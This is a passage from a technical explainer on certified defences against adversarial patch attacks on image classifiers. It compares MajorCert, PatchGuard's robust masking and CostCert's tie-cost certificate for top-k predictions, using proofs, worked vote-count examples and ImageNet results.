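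If the patch could change only one of the three results, label 2 would be safe. Which vote is vulnerable can also depend on where the patch is. A patch near the top might overturn the horizontal-strip vote, and a patch on the left might overturn the vertical-strip vote. Neither vote could then be certified on its own, but the majority would hold as long as no single patch could overturn two votes at once.

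MajorCert improves certified accuracy only slightly. On CIFAR-10 with 5 × 5 patches, it certified 57.8% of pictures, compared with 57.2% for PatchGuard and 57.1% for plain derandomized smoothing in the same tests. With 2 × 2 patches, it certified 71.1%, compared with 69.7% for PatchGuard. In the MajorCert paper, Zhou and colleagues describe the average improvement over derandomized smoothing as 11 times PatchGuard's, but PatchGuard's was only 0.1 points. Clean accuracy improved more, from 84.5% for PatchGuard to 88.1% for MajorCert in the tests with 5 × 5 patches. However, the defender has to train three networks and classify 1,088 ablations per picture (32 horizontal strips, 32 vertical strips and 1,024 blocks), whereas using vertical strips alone requires only 32.

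### PatchGuard's robust masking

PatchGuard removes suspicious evidence before it compares labels. "Evidence" here means the local scores or votes for a label, arranged by their position in the image. A patch can affect only a small window of neighbouring positions, so an attacker has to pack a lot of evidence for a wrong label into that window. Robust masking exploits this as follows:

1. For each label, collect the local evidence and set any negative values to zero.
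2. Slide a window over the grid and add up the label's evidence at each placement. The window is as large as the largest group of outputs that a patch could affect. For BagNet-17 and a 32-pixel patch, this is 6 × 6 positions.
3. Find the window with the most evidence for that label and remove everything in it.
4. Add up the label's remaining evidence.
5. Return the label with the highest remaining total.

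Each label has its own mask, so the defence may remove one part of the image when scoring "cat" and another when scoring "dog". The first step prevents an attacker from using large negative scores against the true label. It lowers BagNet-17's clean accuracy on ImageNette only slightly, from 95.9% to 95.5%.

The proof needs an upper limit on a wrong label's final score. Let O be the label's evidence outside the window that the patch affects, which the attacker cannot change. Let I be the evidence that the attacker puts inside it, and M the evidence that the mask removes. The final score is O + I − M. Xiang and colleagues consider four cases:

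- The mask covers exactly the patch window. Then M = I, and the score is O.
- The mask lands on a separate window. The defence chose that window for having the most evidence, so M is at least I, and the score is at most O.
- The mask covers part of the patch window. M is again at least I, because otherwise the defence would have masked the patch window instead. The attacker's uncovered evidence is no greater than the clean evidence that the mask removes, so the score is at most O.
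- The defence applies no mask. This can happen if it masks only windows that hold more than a share T of the label's total evidence. To stay unmasked, the attacker needs I/(O + I) ≤ T, which limits I to OT/(1 − T) and the score to O/(1 − T).

The default is T = 0, which makes the limit O in every case, so the attacker can't raise a wrong label's score above the evidence that label already has outside the patch window. With a higher threshold, the defense masks fewer clean images, but the attacker can raise a wrong label's score further. On ImageNette with patches covering 2% of the image, raising T from 0 to 0.6 increased clean accuracy from 95.0% to 95.5% and cut certified accuracy from 86.7% to 38.7%.

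### What masking costs the true label

The defence doesn't know which label is true, so it masks the true label's evidence too. In the worst case, the attacker erases the true label's evidence in the patch window, and the mask then removes the window with the most remaining evidence for that label. The image is certified if, for every possible patch window, the true label's remaining evidence is at least as great as each wrong label's evidence outside the patch window.

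Despite this double loss, masking can make a certificate easier to get. Suppose the evidence consists of votes and the mask is exactly the size of the patch window. Let B be the largest number of clean votes for the true label that one mask can remove. Leaving ties aside, the two conditions are

without masking: a(y₀) > a(y) + t

with masking: a(y₀) − B > a(y)

A mask can't remove more than t votes, so B is at most t. Any image that passes the regional check without masking therefore also passes with masking.

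An invented row of votes shows where masking helps. C is again the correct label, every other letter is a different wrong label, and the patch can change three neighbouring votes:

C D E C F G C H I C J

C has four votes and each rival has one. With a plain count, a patch over the second, third and fourth votes can turn all three into votes for J, which then beats C by 4 to 3. Masking removes those three neighbouring votes and leaves J with one. C loses one vote to the patch and another to its own mask, but it still wins by 2 to 1 because its votes are spread out, while the attacker's are next to each other.

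Masking can also make an unattacked prediction wrong. In the row C C C W D E W, the correct label, C, wins a plain count by 3 votes to 2. Its three votes are adjacent, so the mask removes them all. W's two votes are too far apart for one mask to cover both, so W keeps one and wins. This could happen with a small object, because only a few neighbouring views would show it.

Xiang and colleagues reduce this problem by also masking during training. For 20 more rounds, they remove the window with the most evidence for the true label, which trains the network to use evidence from elsewhere in the image. For BagNet-17 on ImageNet with 2% patches, this raised certified accuracy from 13.3% to 26.0%, so about half of PatchGuard's published result depends on the extra training.

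The CostCert paper isolates the effect of the mask by using the same ViT-B network and 19-pixel strips with and without it. These are its first-place results on ImageNet:

| Patch width (pixels) | Clean accuracy, no mask | Clean accuracy, masked | Certified accuracy, no mask | Certified accuracy, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 70.3% | 69.4% | 46.1% | 48.1% |
| 32 | 70.3% | 68.9% | 41.0% | 43.5% |
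| 39 | 70.3% | 68.5% | 37.0% | 40.0% |

Masking raises certified accuracy by 2 to 3 points and lowers clean accuracy by 1 to 2. The trade-off is worse on GTSRB, a set of German traffic sign photos in 43 classes. With patches covering 2.4% of the image, masking raises certified accuracy from 30.1% to 31.5% but lowers clean accuracy from 73.0% to 68.9%.

### Choosing the mask size in advance

With a plain vote count, the patch size is needed only for the proof, whereas PatchGuard also needs an assumed patch size to make the prediction, because that size determines the mask.

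A patch larger than assumed can affect outputs outside the mask, and a single unmasked BagNet score could outweigh all the others. Salman and colleagues point out that a PatchGuard model has 0% certified accuracy against patches larger than its mask allows. PatchGuard's published ImageNet figures for 1%, 2% and 3% patches therefore come from three different settings of the defence.

A mask that is too large keeps the guarantee but removes more evidence than necessary. Xiang and colleagues partly offset this with a tighter proof. If the mask is larger than the patch window and covers it completely, it must also remove some of the wrong label's clean evidence, which lowers that label's limit. On ImageNette, a defence with a mask sized for 3% patches certifies 83.0% of images against 3% patches. With the same mask, the tighter proof certifies 87.1% against 1% patches, close to the 89.0% certified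 with a mask sized for 1% patches.

The loss is greater on CIFAR-10, where BagNet-17 is more sensitive to missing evidence. Against 2 × 2 patches, certified accuracy is 63.8% with a matching mask and 52.8% with a mask sized for 8 × 8 patches.

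## Why comparing labels in pairs loses certificates when k exceeds one

A defender can extend pairwise comparison to a ranked list by counting the rival labels that could overtake the true label. If fewer than k could, the true label must stay in the top k. Clipped BagNet and PatchGuard certify top-k predictions this way. In the CostCert paper, Zhou and colleagues name them as the only earlier patch defences that could do so at the scale of ImageNet. Certificates from this rule are never false, but the rule assumes the attacker can use the same votes for every rival at once. It therefore fails to certify many images whose true label no patch could push out of the top k.

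### Counting the rivals that could overtake

Let t again be the number of ablations that a patch region touches, and a(y) the clean votes of label y. A rival y is a threat to the true label y₀ if

a(y) + t ≥ a(y₀)

The defender counts the threats for each patch region. If every region has fewer than k threats, the image is k-certified. The smallest certified k is therefore one more than the highest number of threats in any region. When k = 1, every region must have zero threats, which is the regional check for first place.

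To see why the rule is sound, suppose a patch pushed the true label out of the top k. At least k rivals would rank above it, each with at least as many votes as the true label. The true label would have at least a(y₀) votes and each of those rivals at most a(y) + t, so a(y) + t ≥ a(y₀) would hold for all of them, making each one a threat. This cannot happen in a region with fewer than k threats. The proof holds however the defence breaks ties, because the inequality counts a tie as a threat.

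Xiang and colleagues give a slightly different version in an appendix to *PatchGuard*. They count a rival only if its upper bound is strictly greater than the true label's lower bound. This ignores possible ties, so it is safe only if the true label wins them. Exact ties are rare when the defence adds up BagNet's fractional scores, but they are common when it counts whole votes, and they decide the outcome for large patches.

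The test adds the same t votes to every rival, so the rivals with the most clean votes are the first that could overtake the true label. The defender therefore only has to compare the true label with the rival that has the kth-most clean votes. For k = 5, a region passes if the fifth-strongest rival would fall short of the true label even with all t touched votes.

### Spending the same votes on every rival

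The attacker has t votes to share among all the rivals, but the rule tests each rival as if it received all t. Zhou and colleagues call this an inflation of the attack budget. Each ImageNet photo has 999 wrong labels, so the tests together allow for 999Δ votes. With 32-pixel patches and 19-pixel strips, Δ is 50 and the total is 49,950 votes, though the photo has only 224.

For a particular k the overstatement is smaller, because the attacker needs only k rivals to overtake the true label. Under the rule, the attacker in effect has kΔ votes. This is no overstatement when k = 1, but when k = 5 it comes to 250 votes, still more than all the ablations cast together.

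Zhou and colleagues use a classifier with three labels to illustrate the problem. A picture of a panda has 17 ablations, of which nine vote "panda", four "dog" and four "cat". One patch region touches three of the "panda" ablations, which leaves six clean votes for "panda" and four for each rival. Three extra votes could bring either "dog" or "cat" to seven. Both therefore count as threats, and the rule certifies the picture only for k = 3, which guarantees nothing because there are only three labels.

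The attacker cannot lift both rivals to seven, because that would take six votes and the patch controls three. If all three votes go to rivals, there are four ways to divide them:

| Extra votes for "dog" | Extra votes for "cat" | "Dog" total | "Cat" total | "Panda" total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 0 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 6 |

Only one rival reaches six in each row, so "panda" comes second at worst, even if it loses every tie. The right answer for this region is k = 2, and CostCert also finds k = 2 for the picture.

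Listing every way to divide the votes would remove the inflation, but it is practical only for tiny examples. Zhou and colleagues give the number of ways to divide Δ votes among the wrong labels as a binomial coefficient, which is about 10⁸⁶ for 50 votes and 999 wrong labels.

In *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing*, Jia, Cao and colleagues (2019) had already found a way to avoid the double counting for attacks that make a faint change to the whole image. Their classifier ranks labels by how often they win when random noise is added to the image. If k rivals all match the true label's probability, then the average probability of any group of them must match it too. Jia and colleagues therefore put an upper limit on a group's combined probability and divide it by the number of labels in the group. They try every group size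 from 1 to k, with each group containing the weakest of the k strongest rivals, and use the size that gives the lowest result.

The same reasoning works for the panda. "Dog" and "cat" have eight clean votes between them and can gain three more, for an average of 5.5. At least one of them must therefore stay below the six votes for "panda". Pairwise comparison cannot show this because it compares "panda" with each rival separately.

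### How the smallest certified k jumps to 1,000

On ImageNet, a difference of one vote can make a strong guarantee meaningless. In an invented example, a photo of a marmot gets 101 votes for "marmot" and 123 for "beaver", and a 32-pixel patch can touch 50 neighbouring "marmot" strips, leaving "marmot" with 51 votes. The other 998 labels start with no votes and could reach 50 at most, so only "beaver" can outrank "marmot", and the smallest certified k is 2.

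Now suppose one more strip had voted "beaver" instead of "marmot". The patch could then leave "marmot" with 50 votes, and any label that started with none could tie with it. Comparing labels in pairs therefore counts all 999 rivals as threats, and the smallest certified k rises from 2 to 1,000. But the attacker has only enough votes to lift one of the 998 labels other than "beaver" to 50. "Marmot" would come third at worst, behind "beaver" and that one label, so a certificate for k = 3 would be valid.

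The jump occurs whenever some patch region leaves the true label with t clean votes or fewer, because every label with no clean votes then becomes a threat. If the true label keeps more than t, a rival needs at least one clean vote to be a threat. With a 32-pixel patch, there are then at most 224 − 50 − 51 = 123 clean votes for rivals, and so at most 123 threats. The smallest certified k for a photo is therefore either at most 124 or exactly 1,000.

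A true label with more than 2Δ votes is safe from the jump wherever the patch is, since it keeps more than Δ clean votes. With fewer, it depends on how the votes are arranged. These are the thresholds for 19-pixel strips:

| Patch width (pixels) | Strips touched, of 224 | Votes that guarantee a certificate for some k below 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 34 | 69 |
| 32 | 50 | 101 |
| 48 | 66 | 133 |
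| 64 | 82 | 165 |
| 80 | 98 | 197 |
| 93 | 111 | 223 |
| 94 | 112 | 225, more than the photo has |

The last row is the point of total failure. Suppose all N ablations vote for the true label. The patch can take Δ of those votes and give them to any rival, which leaves the true label with N − Δ. Every rival is then a threat if

Δ ≥ N − Δ, which is the same as Δ ≥ N/2

When every vote goes to the true label, the rule fails once Δ reaches half of 224, or 112. By Levine and Feizi's strip formula, Δ = m + s − 1, with s = 19, this happens at m = 112 − 19 + 1 = 94 pixels, the side of a square covering about 18% of the photo. A photo with fewer votes for its true label cannot do better, so the rule cannot certify any photo against patches 94 or more pixels wide, for any k from 1 to 999.

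With ViT-B as the base classifier, Zhou and colleagues found 2,365 ImageNet photos for which all 224 strips vote for the true label. A 96-pixel patch can change 114 of those votes, leaving the true label with 110. Lifting two rivals to 110 would take 220 votes, so the true label can't fall below second place. Pairwise comparison still gives all 2,365 photos a smallest certified k of 1,000.

### Whether masking avoids the failure

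With PatchGuard's robust masking, a rival can finish with no more than its own clean votes, while the true label can lose a further B votes to its own mask. A rival is therefore a threat when

a(y) ≥ a(y₀) − B

Labels with no clean votes are now threats only if a single mask can cover all of the true label's clean votes. If those votes are spread across the photo, the true label can avoid these threats with far fewer votes than it would need without masking. Masking can therefore delay the jump to 1,000 but can't make it happen sooner.

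For strips, though, masking doesn't move the point of total failure. Once a patch touches at least half the strips, one mask can cover all the strips it misses. If every strip in the clean photo votes for the true label, the patch changes the votes of the strips it touches and the mask removes the rest, leaving the true label with zero. If the attacker gives all the changed votes to one rival, that rival's mask removes them too. Every label then has a score of zero, and the tie-breaking rule determines the answer.

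If ties count as threats, all 999 rivals are threats and the smallest certified k is 1,000. Under the strict version in PatchGuard's appendix, which doesn't count them, no rival is a threat and the photo would be certified for first place. That certificate would be wrong unless the true label won the tie. Zhou and colleagues count ties as threats, and in their tests PatchGuard certifies no ImageNet photos against 96-pixel patches, with or without masking.

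The 94-pixel limit comes partly from using full-height strips. On BagNet-17's grid of local outputs, a 96-pixel patch affects only 14 × 14 = 196 of the 676 outputs, or 29%. With this network and masking, Xiang and colleagues certified that the true label ranks first for 50.7% of ImageNette images against 96-pixel patches, with 91.1% clean accuracy. Their defence does no better than random guessing at 192 pixels, where the patch can affect every output.

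Some of the budget inflation also remains with masking. To keep the mask from removing any of a rival's clean votes, the attacker must give that rival at least as many votes in the patch region as it has in its densest clean window. The pairwise rule assumes that the attacker can do this for every rival, though the attacker may have enough votes for only a few. The inflation is milder than without masking because a rival with few clean votes needs little protection and gains little from it.

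### The smallest certified k on ImageNet

Zhou and colleagues measured how often these failures occur. They used ImageNet's 50,000 validation photos, 19-pixel strips and ViT-B, and widened the patch from 16 to 112 pixels in steps of 16. For each photo they recorded the smallest k that PatchGuard could certify with and without its mask. Without the mask, PatchGuard uses the same top-k rule as Clipped BagNet, which is built around BagNet and hard to combine with a vision transformer.

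Even with 16-pixel patches, which cover 0.5% of the photo, the smallest certified k averaged 199 with masking and 333 without. These averages rose at an increasing rate as the patch grew, reaching 1,000 at 96 pixels. The median stayed low for small patches, then reached 1,000 at 48 pixels without masking and at 80 pixels with it.

The mean and median differ so much because most photos have a smallest certified k of either exactly 1,000 or 1 or slightly more. A mean of 333 is about what would result if a third of the photos were at 1,000 and the rest were close to 1. With masking, a mean of 199 corresponds to about a fifth of the photos at 1,000. The median stays low as long as fewer than half the photos are at 1,000.

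The paper gives the median at 32 pixels as 1 for both versions, but its table of certified accuracies contradicts this. With masking, 43.5% of photos are certified for k = 1 and 52.5% for k = 2, so the median must be 2. Without masking, 49.8% are certified for k = 3 and 51.2% for k = 4, so the median must be 4. The later jump from 4 to 1,000 without masking required only a few more per cent of the photos to move to 1,000.

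The accelerating means are harder to explain, since each 16-pixel step adds the same 16 votes to the attack budget. One likely reason is that the base classifier labels many photos almost unanimously. Small patches push only photos with weak support for the true label up to 1,000. As the threshold approaches 224 votes, each step also affects many photos with strong support.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the high values to budget inflation, but the means overstate its effect because they include photos that no analysis of the votes could certify, along with those that a sharper analysis could. For about 12% of the photos, the true label is outside the top five even without a patch. If the true label gets no votes, every other label ties with it or beats it, so the photo can't be certified from the votes for any k below 1,000.

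Comparing methods on the same photo avoids this problem. For the marmot photo from the CostCert paper, these are the smallest certified values:

| Patch width (pixels) | PatchGuard without masking | PatchGuard with masking | CostCert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 48 | 1,000 | 7 | 4 |
| 80 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 11 |

CostCert and the unmasked version of PatchGuard use the same votes, so their columns differ only because of the analysis. At a patch size of 48 pixels, each of 999 labels could overtake "marmot" in a pairwise comparison, but no patch of that size can lift more than three of them above it at once.

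## Certifying by the cheapest way to displace the true label

Pairwise comparison overstates the attacker's power because it lets the attacker count the same votes toward every rival. A defender could correct this by trying every way of dividing the votes the patch touches among the rivals, but even a single ImageNet photo allows too many divisions to check. The defender only needs to check the division that displaces the true label with the fewest votes. If the attacker doesn't control enough votes for that one, no other division will work either.

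### Counting the ways to divide the votes

Suppose a patch region touches Δ ablations and the classifier has L labels. A vote for the true label would only help it stay in the top k, so the attacker gives all Δ votes to the L − 1 wrong labels. The ranking depends only on each label's total, so it doesn't matter which ablation votes for which label.

A standard counting method called stars and bars gives the number of possible divisions. Each vote is a star, and a bar separates one label's votes from the next label's. In the panda example, the attacker has three votes and two rivals, "dog" and "cat", so there are three stars and one bar. The row ★★|★ gives two votes to "dog" and one to "cat", and the row |★★★ gives all three to "cat". The bar can go in four places, which matches the four divisions listed earlier.

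With L − 1 rivals there are L − 2 bars. Each row of Δ stars and L − 2 bars describes exactly one division, so the number of divisions is the number of ways to choose which of the Δ + L − 2 places hold stars:

(Δ + L − 2)! / [ Δ! × (L − 2)! ]

For ImageNet and a 32-pixel patch, Δ is 50 and L is 1,000. That makes 1,048 places for 50 stars, and

1048! / (50! × 998!) ≈ 1.05 × 10⁸⁶

This count is for a single patch region. If the defender also tracked which ablation cast which vote, each region would have 999⁵⁰ cases, or about 10¹⁵⁰.

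A shorter list of labels doesn't help enough. The traffic sign dataset GTSRB has only 43 classes, but a 35-pixel patch touches 53 strips in a 224-pixel-wide image, so the attacker can still divide the votes in about 8 × 10²⁶ ways.

MajorCert, the earlier defence by Zhou and colleagues, checks every combination of the winning labels from three separate votes, but it does not divide up individual ablations. On CIFAR-10, each vote has at most ten possible winners, so a patch region has at most 1,000 combinations.

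### The smallest tie cost

Zhou and colleagues presented CostCert at the 2025 International Conference on Software Quality, Reliability and Security. It asks for each patch region how many votes the attacker would have to add, at a minimum, for k rivals to draw level with the true label. For a chosen k, the defender does the following for every region:

1. Discard the votes of all ablations that the region touches, which leaves the clean votes a(y).
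2. Count the labels that have at least as many clean votes as the true label y₀, including y₀ itself. Call this number n.
3. Among the labels with fewer clean votes than y₀, take the k − n + 1 strongest.
4. Work out how many votes each of these labels needs to tie with y₀, and add up these gaps. The sum is the smallest tie cost.
5. Compare the cost with the attack budget Δ. The region passes if the cost is greater than Δ.

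If every region passes, the image is k-certified.

The number k − n + 1 in step 3 is how many more rivals the attacker must lift level with the true label or above it. To push the true label out of the top k, the attacker needs k rivals in that position. There are n − 1 there already, which leaves k − (n − 1) to lift. If at least k rivals are already level or ahead, the attacker doesn't need to lift any, and the region fails.

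As a formula, the smallest tie cost for one region is

C = (k − n + 1) × a(y₀) − [sum of a(y) over the k − n + 1 strongest labels below y₀]

It is sometimes easier to take the k strongest rivals, whether or not they are behind the true label, and count any negative gap as zero:

C = sum of max(0, a(y₀) − a(y)) over the k strongest rivals

The two formulas give the same number, because a rival label that already ties or beats the true label adds nothing to the second sum. Both count a tie as a success for the attacker. Zhou and colleagues place the true label last in any tie, so the certificate holds whatever tie-breaking rule the classifier uses.

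### Finding the smallest certified k

The defender doesn't have to repeat the calculation for every k. For a given region, the defender lists the rivals from most clean votes to fewest, then goes down the list subtracting each rival's gap from the attacker's budget, stopping at the first rival whose gap exceeds what remains. If r rivals fit within the budget, the region passes for k = r + 1 but not for k = r. The smallest certified k for the whole image is the highest value of r + 1 over all regions. The paper's program works similarly, adding labels one at a time in descending order of clean votes.

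This takes little computation. With a 32-pixel patch and 19-pixel strips, an ImageNet photo has 174 clean votes in each region, so at most 174 labels receive a clean vote there. The other labels all have the same gap, a(y₀), so the defender can handle them together with one division. Even if the program recounts all 224 votes for each of the 193 patch positions, it reads only about 43,000 votes per photo.

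Zhou and colleagues report a time of 1,048 seconds for the 50,000 photos in the ImageNet validation set, or about 21 milliseconds per photo. This appears to include only the time spent analyzing the votes, since they ran the base classifier separately on a GPU cluster. Classifying the ablations takes a similar amount of time. ViT-B needed about 31 milliseconds per photo in tests by Salman and colleagues, which used different hardware.

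### Two examples

In the panda picture, one patch region touches three "panda" ablations and leaves six clean votes for "panda", four for "dog" and four for "cat". No rival is level with "panda", so n is 1. For k = 2, the attacker must lift both rivals, which costs

C = 2 × 6 − (4 + 4) = 4 votes

The patch controls only three votes, so the region passes for k = 2. It fails for k = 1 because the attacker needs to raise only one rival label, which takes 6 − 4 = 2 votes.

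The certificate also requires every other region to pass. Suppose a region touches j "panda" ablations and 3 − j ablations that vote for the rivals. "Panda" then has 9 − j clean votes, and the rivals have 5 + j between them. The cost for k = 2 is

2 × (9 − j) − (5 + j) = 13 − 3j

This is lowest when j is 3, where it equals the value of 4 already found. Every region therefore passes, and the picture's smallest certified k is 2.

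In the next example, which is invented, one rival is already ahead of the true label. A patch region can change 20 votes. The true label has 40 clean votes, three rivals have 45, 30 and 22, and all other labels have none.

| Rival's clean votes | Votes needed to tie at 40 | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 10 | 10 |
| 22 | 18 | 28 |
| 0 | 40 | 68 |

Pairwise comparison checks each number in the middle column against the budget of 20. Three rivals need 20 votes or fewer, so it certifies k = 4. CostCert checks the running total instead. The budget covers the first two rivals together but not all three, so the smallest certified k is 3.

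The formula gives the same answer. Here n is 2, because the true label and one rival each have at least 40 clean votes. For k = 3, the attacker must raise 3 − 2 + 1 = 2 more rivals to 40 votes, which takes 2 × 40 − (30 + 22) = 28 votes. Raising the rival with 30 uses 10 votes and leaves the attacker with 10, but the next rival needs 18.

### Why the certificate is sound

The proof assumes that an attack has succeeded and works out how many votes it must have used.

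1. Suppose a patch pushes the true label out of the top k. At least k rivals now rank above it, and each has at least as many votes as the true label.
2. The patch can't remove clean votes, so the true label still has at least a(y₀) votes. Each of the k rivals therefore has at least a(y₀) too.
3. A rival's votes are its clean votes plus any votes it gets from touched ablations. Rival y must have received at least a(y₀) − a(y) votes from touched ablations, or none if this number is negative.
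4. Each ablation casts one vote, so no touched vote can count for two rivals. The k rivals together received at least the sum of their gaps.
5. That sum is at least the smallest tie cost. The patch touched at most Δ ablations, so the smallest tie cost is at most Δ.

If the number of votes the attacker must add is greater than Δ in every region, step 5 is impossible, so no such patch exists. Zhou and colleagues prove the same result in the opposite direction. They show that if an attacker adds fewer votes than the smallest number needed for k other labels to tie with the true label, at most k labels, including the true one, can have as many votes as the true label. They then observe that the touched votes of any attacked image are one way of adding votes.

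Unlike pairwise comparison, the proof depends on step 4. If the base classifier could vote for several labels at once, as in some of Levine and Feizi's experiments, three touched ablations would be enough to raise both "dog" and "cat" to seven votes, and CostCert's certificate for the panda would be false. Abstentions do not invalidate the certificate, because an ablation that casts no vote only leaves the attacker with fewer votes to assign.

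The original Clipped BagNet has the same problem as multiple votes. It gives every label a separate score at each position, so a patch could raise all the rivals' scores there at once. Comparing labels in pairs therefore doesn't exaggerate what the attacker can do. This comparison inflates the attacker's budget only when a defence counts one vote per ablation, as the ViT-B version does.

### Why the strongest rivals are the cheapest to lift

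Step 5 relies on the k strongest rivals being the set that requires the least total effort from the attacker. Any other set of k rivals must include some label y that is weaker than, or level with, a label z outside the set. Replacing y with z can't increase the total effort, because z's gap is no larger than y's. Repeating such swaps eventually produces the k strongest rivals without ever increasing the effort, so the original set required at least as much.

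In the example with 40 clean votes for the true label, an attacker who needs one more rival could choose the one with 22 votes and close a gap of 18, or choose the one with 30 votes and close a gap of only 10.

Without this argument, the defender might have to compare all possible sets of rivals, about 8 trillion for k = 5 and 999 wrong labels. Sorting the labels once avoids these comparisons.

The sorting works because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, every patch in the same region leaves the same set of clean votes, so all those patches share a single order of labels. The final vote counts can't be sorted this way because, before the attack, the defender knows only a lower and an upper bound for each, and two labels whose ranges overlap could finish in either order.

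A related problem in data poisoning shows how much simpler this makes the calculation. There, the attacker corrupts training examples instead of the image to be classified. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) defends against this by training many networks on separate parts of the training data, so that each corrupted example affects at most one network. The networks vote, and the two leading labels go into a second round. An attacker can defeat this defence by getting two rival labels above the predicted label in the first round, which is the same task as pushing a label out of the top two.

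In that setting, the attacker also chooses which networks to corrupt. Taking a vote from the predicted label and giving it to one rival closes that rival's gap by two and the other rival's gap by one. Taking the vote from a fourth label instead closes only the first rival's gap, by one. Rezaei and colleagues find the best mixture of these changes by dynamic programming, which builds the answer up from smaller versions of the same problem. They use a different technique to obtain a bound when the networks' training sets overlap.

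CostCert avoids this difficulty by considering one patch region at a time. The region determines which votes the attacker controls, and the defender removes all of them before measuring the gaps. Each vote the attacker then adds narrows one gap by one.

### When the test fails, the attacker has a plan

Suppose the smallest tie cost for some region is no more than the number of ablations the region touches. An attacker who can choose the votes of those ablations gives each of the k strongest rivals exactly enough votes to reach a(y₀), gives any left over to one of them, and gives none to the true label. The true label then has a(y₀) votes and k rivals have at least as many, so it drops out of the top k if it loses the ties.

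In the 40-vote example, the attacker can carry out this plan for k = 2. The rival with 45 votes is already ahead of the true label. The attacker gives all 20 votes to the rival with 30, raising it to 50, and the true label comes third.

With wrap-around strips, every patch region touches the full Δ strips. CostCert therefore certifies an image exactly when its true label stays in the top k however the attacker relabels the touched ablations, provided ties go against the true label. As with the regional check for first place, certifying more images would need information about the base classifier.

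A known tie-breaking rule can make a difference of a vote or two. Under Levine and Feizi's rule, a rival with a larger index than the true label must get one vote more than the true label has. The defender can account for this by changing each rival's cost to

max(0, a(y₀) − a(y) + 1(y > y₀))

The index term 1(y > y₀) adds the extra vote for such a rival. The defender then sorts the rivals by how many votes the attacker needs to make each one outrank the true label, instead of by clean votes, and the swap argument still holds. In the 40-vote example, a budget of 28 is just enough for the attacker to bring the rivals with 30 and 22 votes into a tie with the true label. If the true label won either tie, the attack would need a 29th vote, and the image would be certified for k = 3. The standard version of CostCert does not certify such cases.

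An earlier certificate for random ablations has nearly the same form. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations*, consider attackers who may change a limited number of pixels anywhere in the image. Each ablation shows a random selection of e pixels out of d. If the attacker changes r pixels, the share of ablations that show at least one changed pixel is

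δ = 1 − C(d − r, e) / C(d, e)

where C(d, e) is the number of ways to choose e pixels from d. Let p₀ be the share of ablations that vote for the true label. Take the k strongest rivals, and let S be the combined share of the j weakest among them. The true label stays in the top k if, for at least one j from 1 to k,

p₀ − δ > (S + δ) / j

Multiplying by j and moving S to the left gives

j × (p₀ − δ) − S > δ

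This is the tie cost test with shares in place of votes. The left side is the amount needed to raise j rivals to the true label's lowest possible share, and the right side is the attacker's budget. Trying every j has the same effect as leaving out rivals that are already ahead.

Jia and colleagues subtract the whole of δ from the true label's share, as though every touched ablation had voted for it, because there are too many possible sets of changed pixels to check each one separately. A patch, however, has only a few hundred possible positions, so CostCert can look up how the touched strips voted and count only the votes that the true label actually loses.

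The tests also differ in how exact they are. Jia and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions about the base classifier, nobody can improve on their certificate when k is 1. When k is larger, an improvement of at most one pixel might be possible. Proving exactness there would require dividing a finite set of ablations into groups of precisely the required sizes, which isn't always possible. CostCert doesn't have this problem because every gap is a whole number of votes, which the attacker can fill exactly.

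### Images with more than one true label

A photo of a desk might have two true labels, "keyboard" and "mouse". For such images, Zhou and colleagues suggest running the test once for each true label, with that label as y₀. If every run succeeds for the same k, all the true labels stay in the top k under attack.

The formal proof and the experiments are left to later work, but the main step is simple. All the true labels stay in the top k under every patch exactly when each one does, so checking them separately gives the same guarantee as checking them together. In each check, the other true labels count as rivals because they also take up places in the top k, so k must be at least the number of true labels.

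### When every ablation agrees

The formula becomes very simple when all N ablations of an image vote for the true label. A patch touches Δ of them and leaves the true label with N − Δ clean votes. No other label has any, so the attacker must pay N − Δ for each rival, and k rivals cost k × (N − Δ). The image is k-certified if

k × (N − Δ) > Δ, which is the same as k > Δ / (N − Δ)

For a 96-pixel patch and 19-pixel strips, N is 224 and Δ is 114. The right-hand side is 114/110, or about 1.04, so the smallest certified k is 2. This agrees with the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, in which CostCert certified all 2,365 unanimous ImageNet photos for k = 2.

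The rule gives these values for other patch widths:

| Patch width (pixels) | Strips touched | Strips untouched | Δ / (N − Δ) | Smallest certified k if all strips agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 50 | 174 | 0.29 | 1 |
| 93 | 111 | 113 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 96 | 114 | 110 | 1.04 | 2 |
| 131 | 149 | 75 | 1.99 | 2 |
| 160 | 178 | 46 | 3.87 | 4 |
| 192 | 210 | 14 | 15 | 16 |
| 206 | 224 | 0 | undefined | 1,000 |

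At 192 pixels, the attacker has exactly enough votes to raise 15 rival labels to a tie with the true label, so the certificate holds only for k ≥ 16. At 206 pixels, a patch touches every strip, leaving no unaffected votes to support a certificate.

These are also the best values that any photo can reach. The true label can have at most N − Δ clean votes, so lifting k rivals takes at most k × (N − Δ) votes. For a given k, certificates are therefore possible only while Δ is less than k/(k + 1) of all the ablations, which is a half for k = 1, two thirds for k = 2 and five sixths for k = 5. With 19-pixel strips, the widest patches that meet these limits are 93, 131 and 168 pixels. For every k below 1,000, pairwise comparison can certify patches no wider than 93 pixels.

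### Photos with weaker support

A similar count limits how bad the smallest certified k can get when the ablations disagree. Suppose the true label keeps at least c clean votes wherever the patch is, with c at least 1. After a successful attack on the top k, the true label and k rivals would all have c votes or more. That takes (k + 1) × c votes, and the photo has only 224. The photo is therefore k-certified whenever

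(k + 1) × c > 224

If c is 50, the smallest k for which the photo is certified is at most 4. Even if c is 1, it is at most 224. It is 1,000 only if some patch can touch every strip that voted for the true label, or if no strip voted for it. In the invented photo with votes for "marmot" and "beaver", losing one vote raised the smallest certified k from 2 to 1,000 under pairwise comparison, but raises it only from 2 to 3 under this test.

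For the real marmot photo in the CostCert paper, the smallest certified k against an 80-pixel patch is 11. Since CostCert can't certify the photo for k = 10, there must be a region where the attacker can bring ten rival labels level with "marmot" or above it. Eleven labels then share the 224 votes, so "marmot" keeps at most 20 clean votes in that region, whereas pairwise comparison would need more than 98.

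### What changes from pairwise comparison

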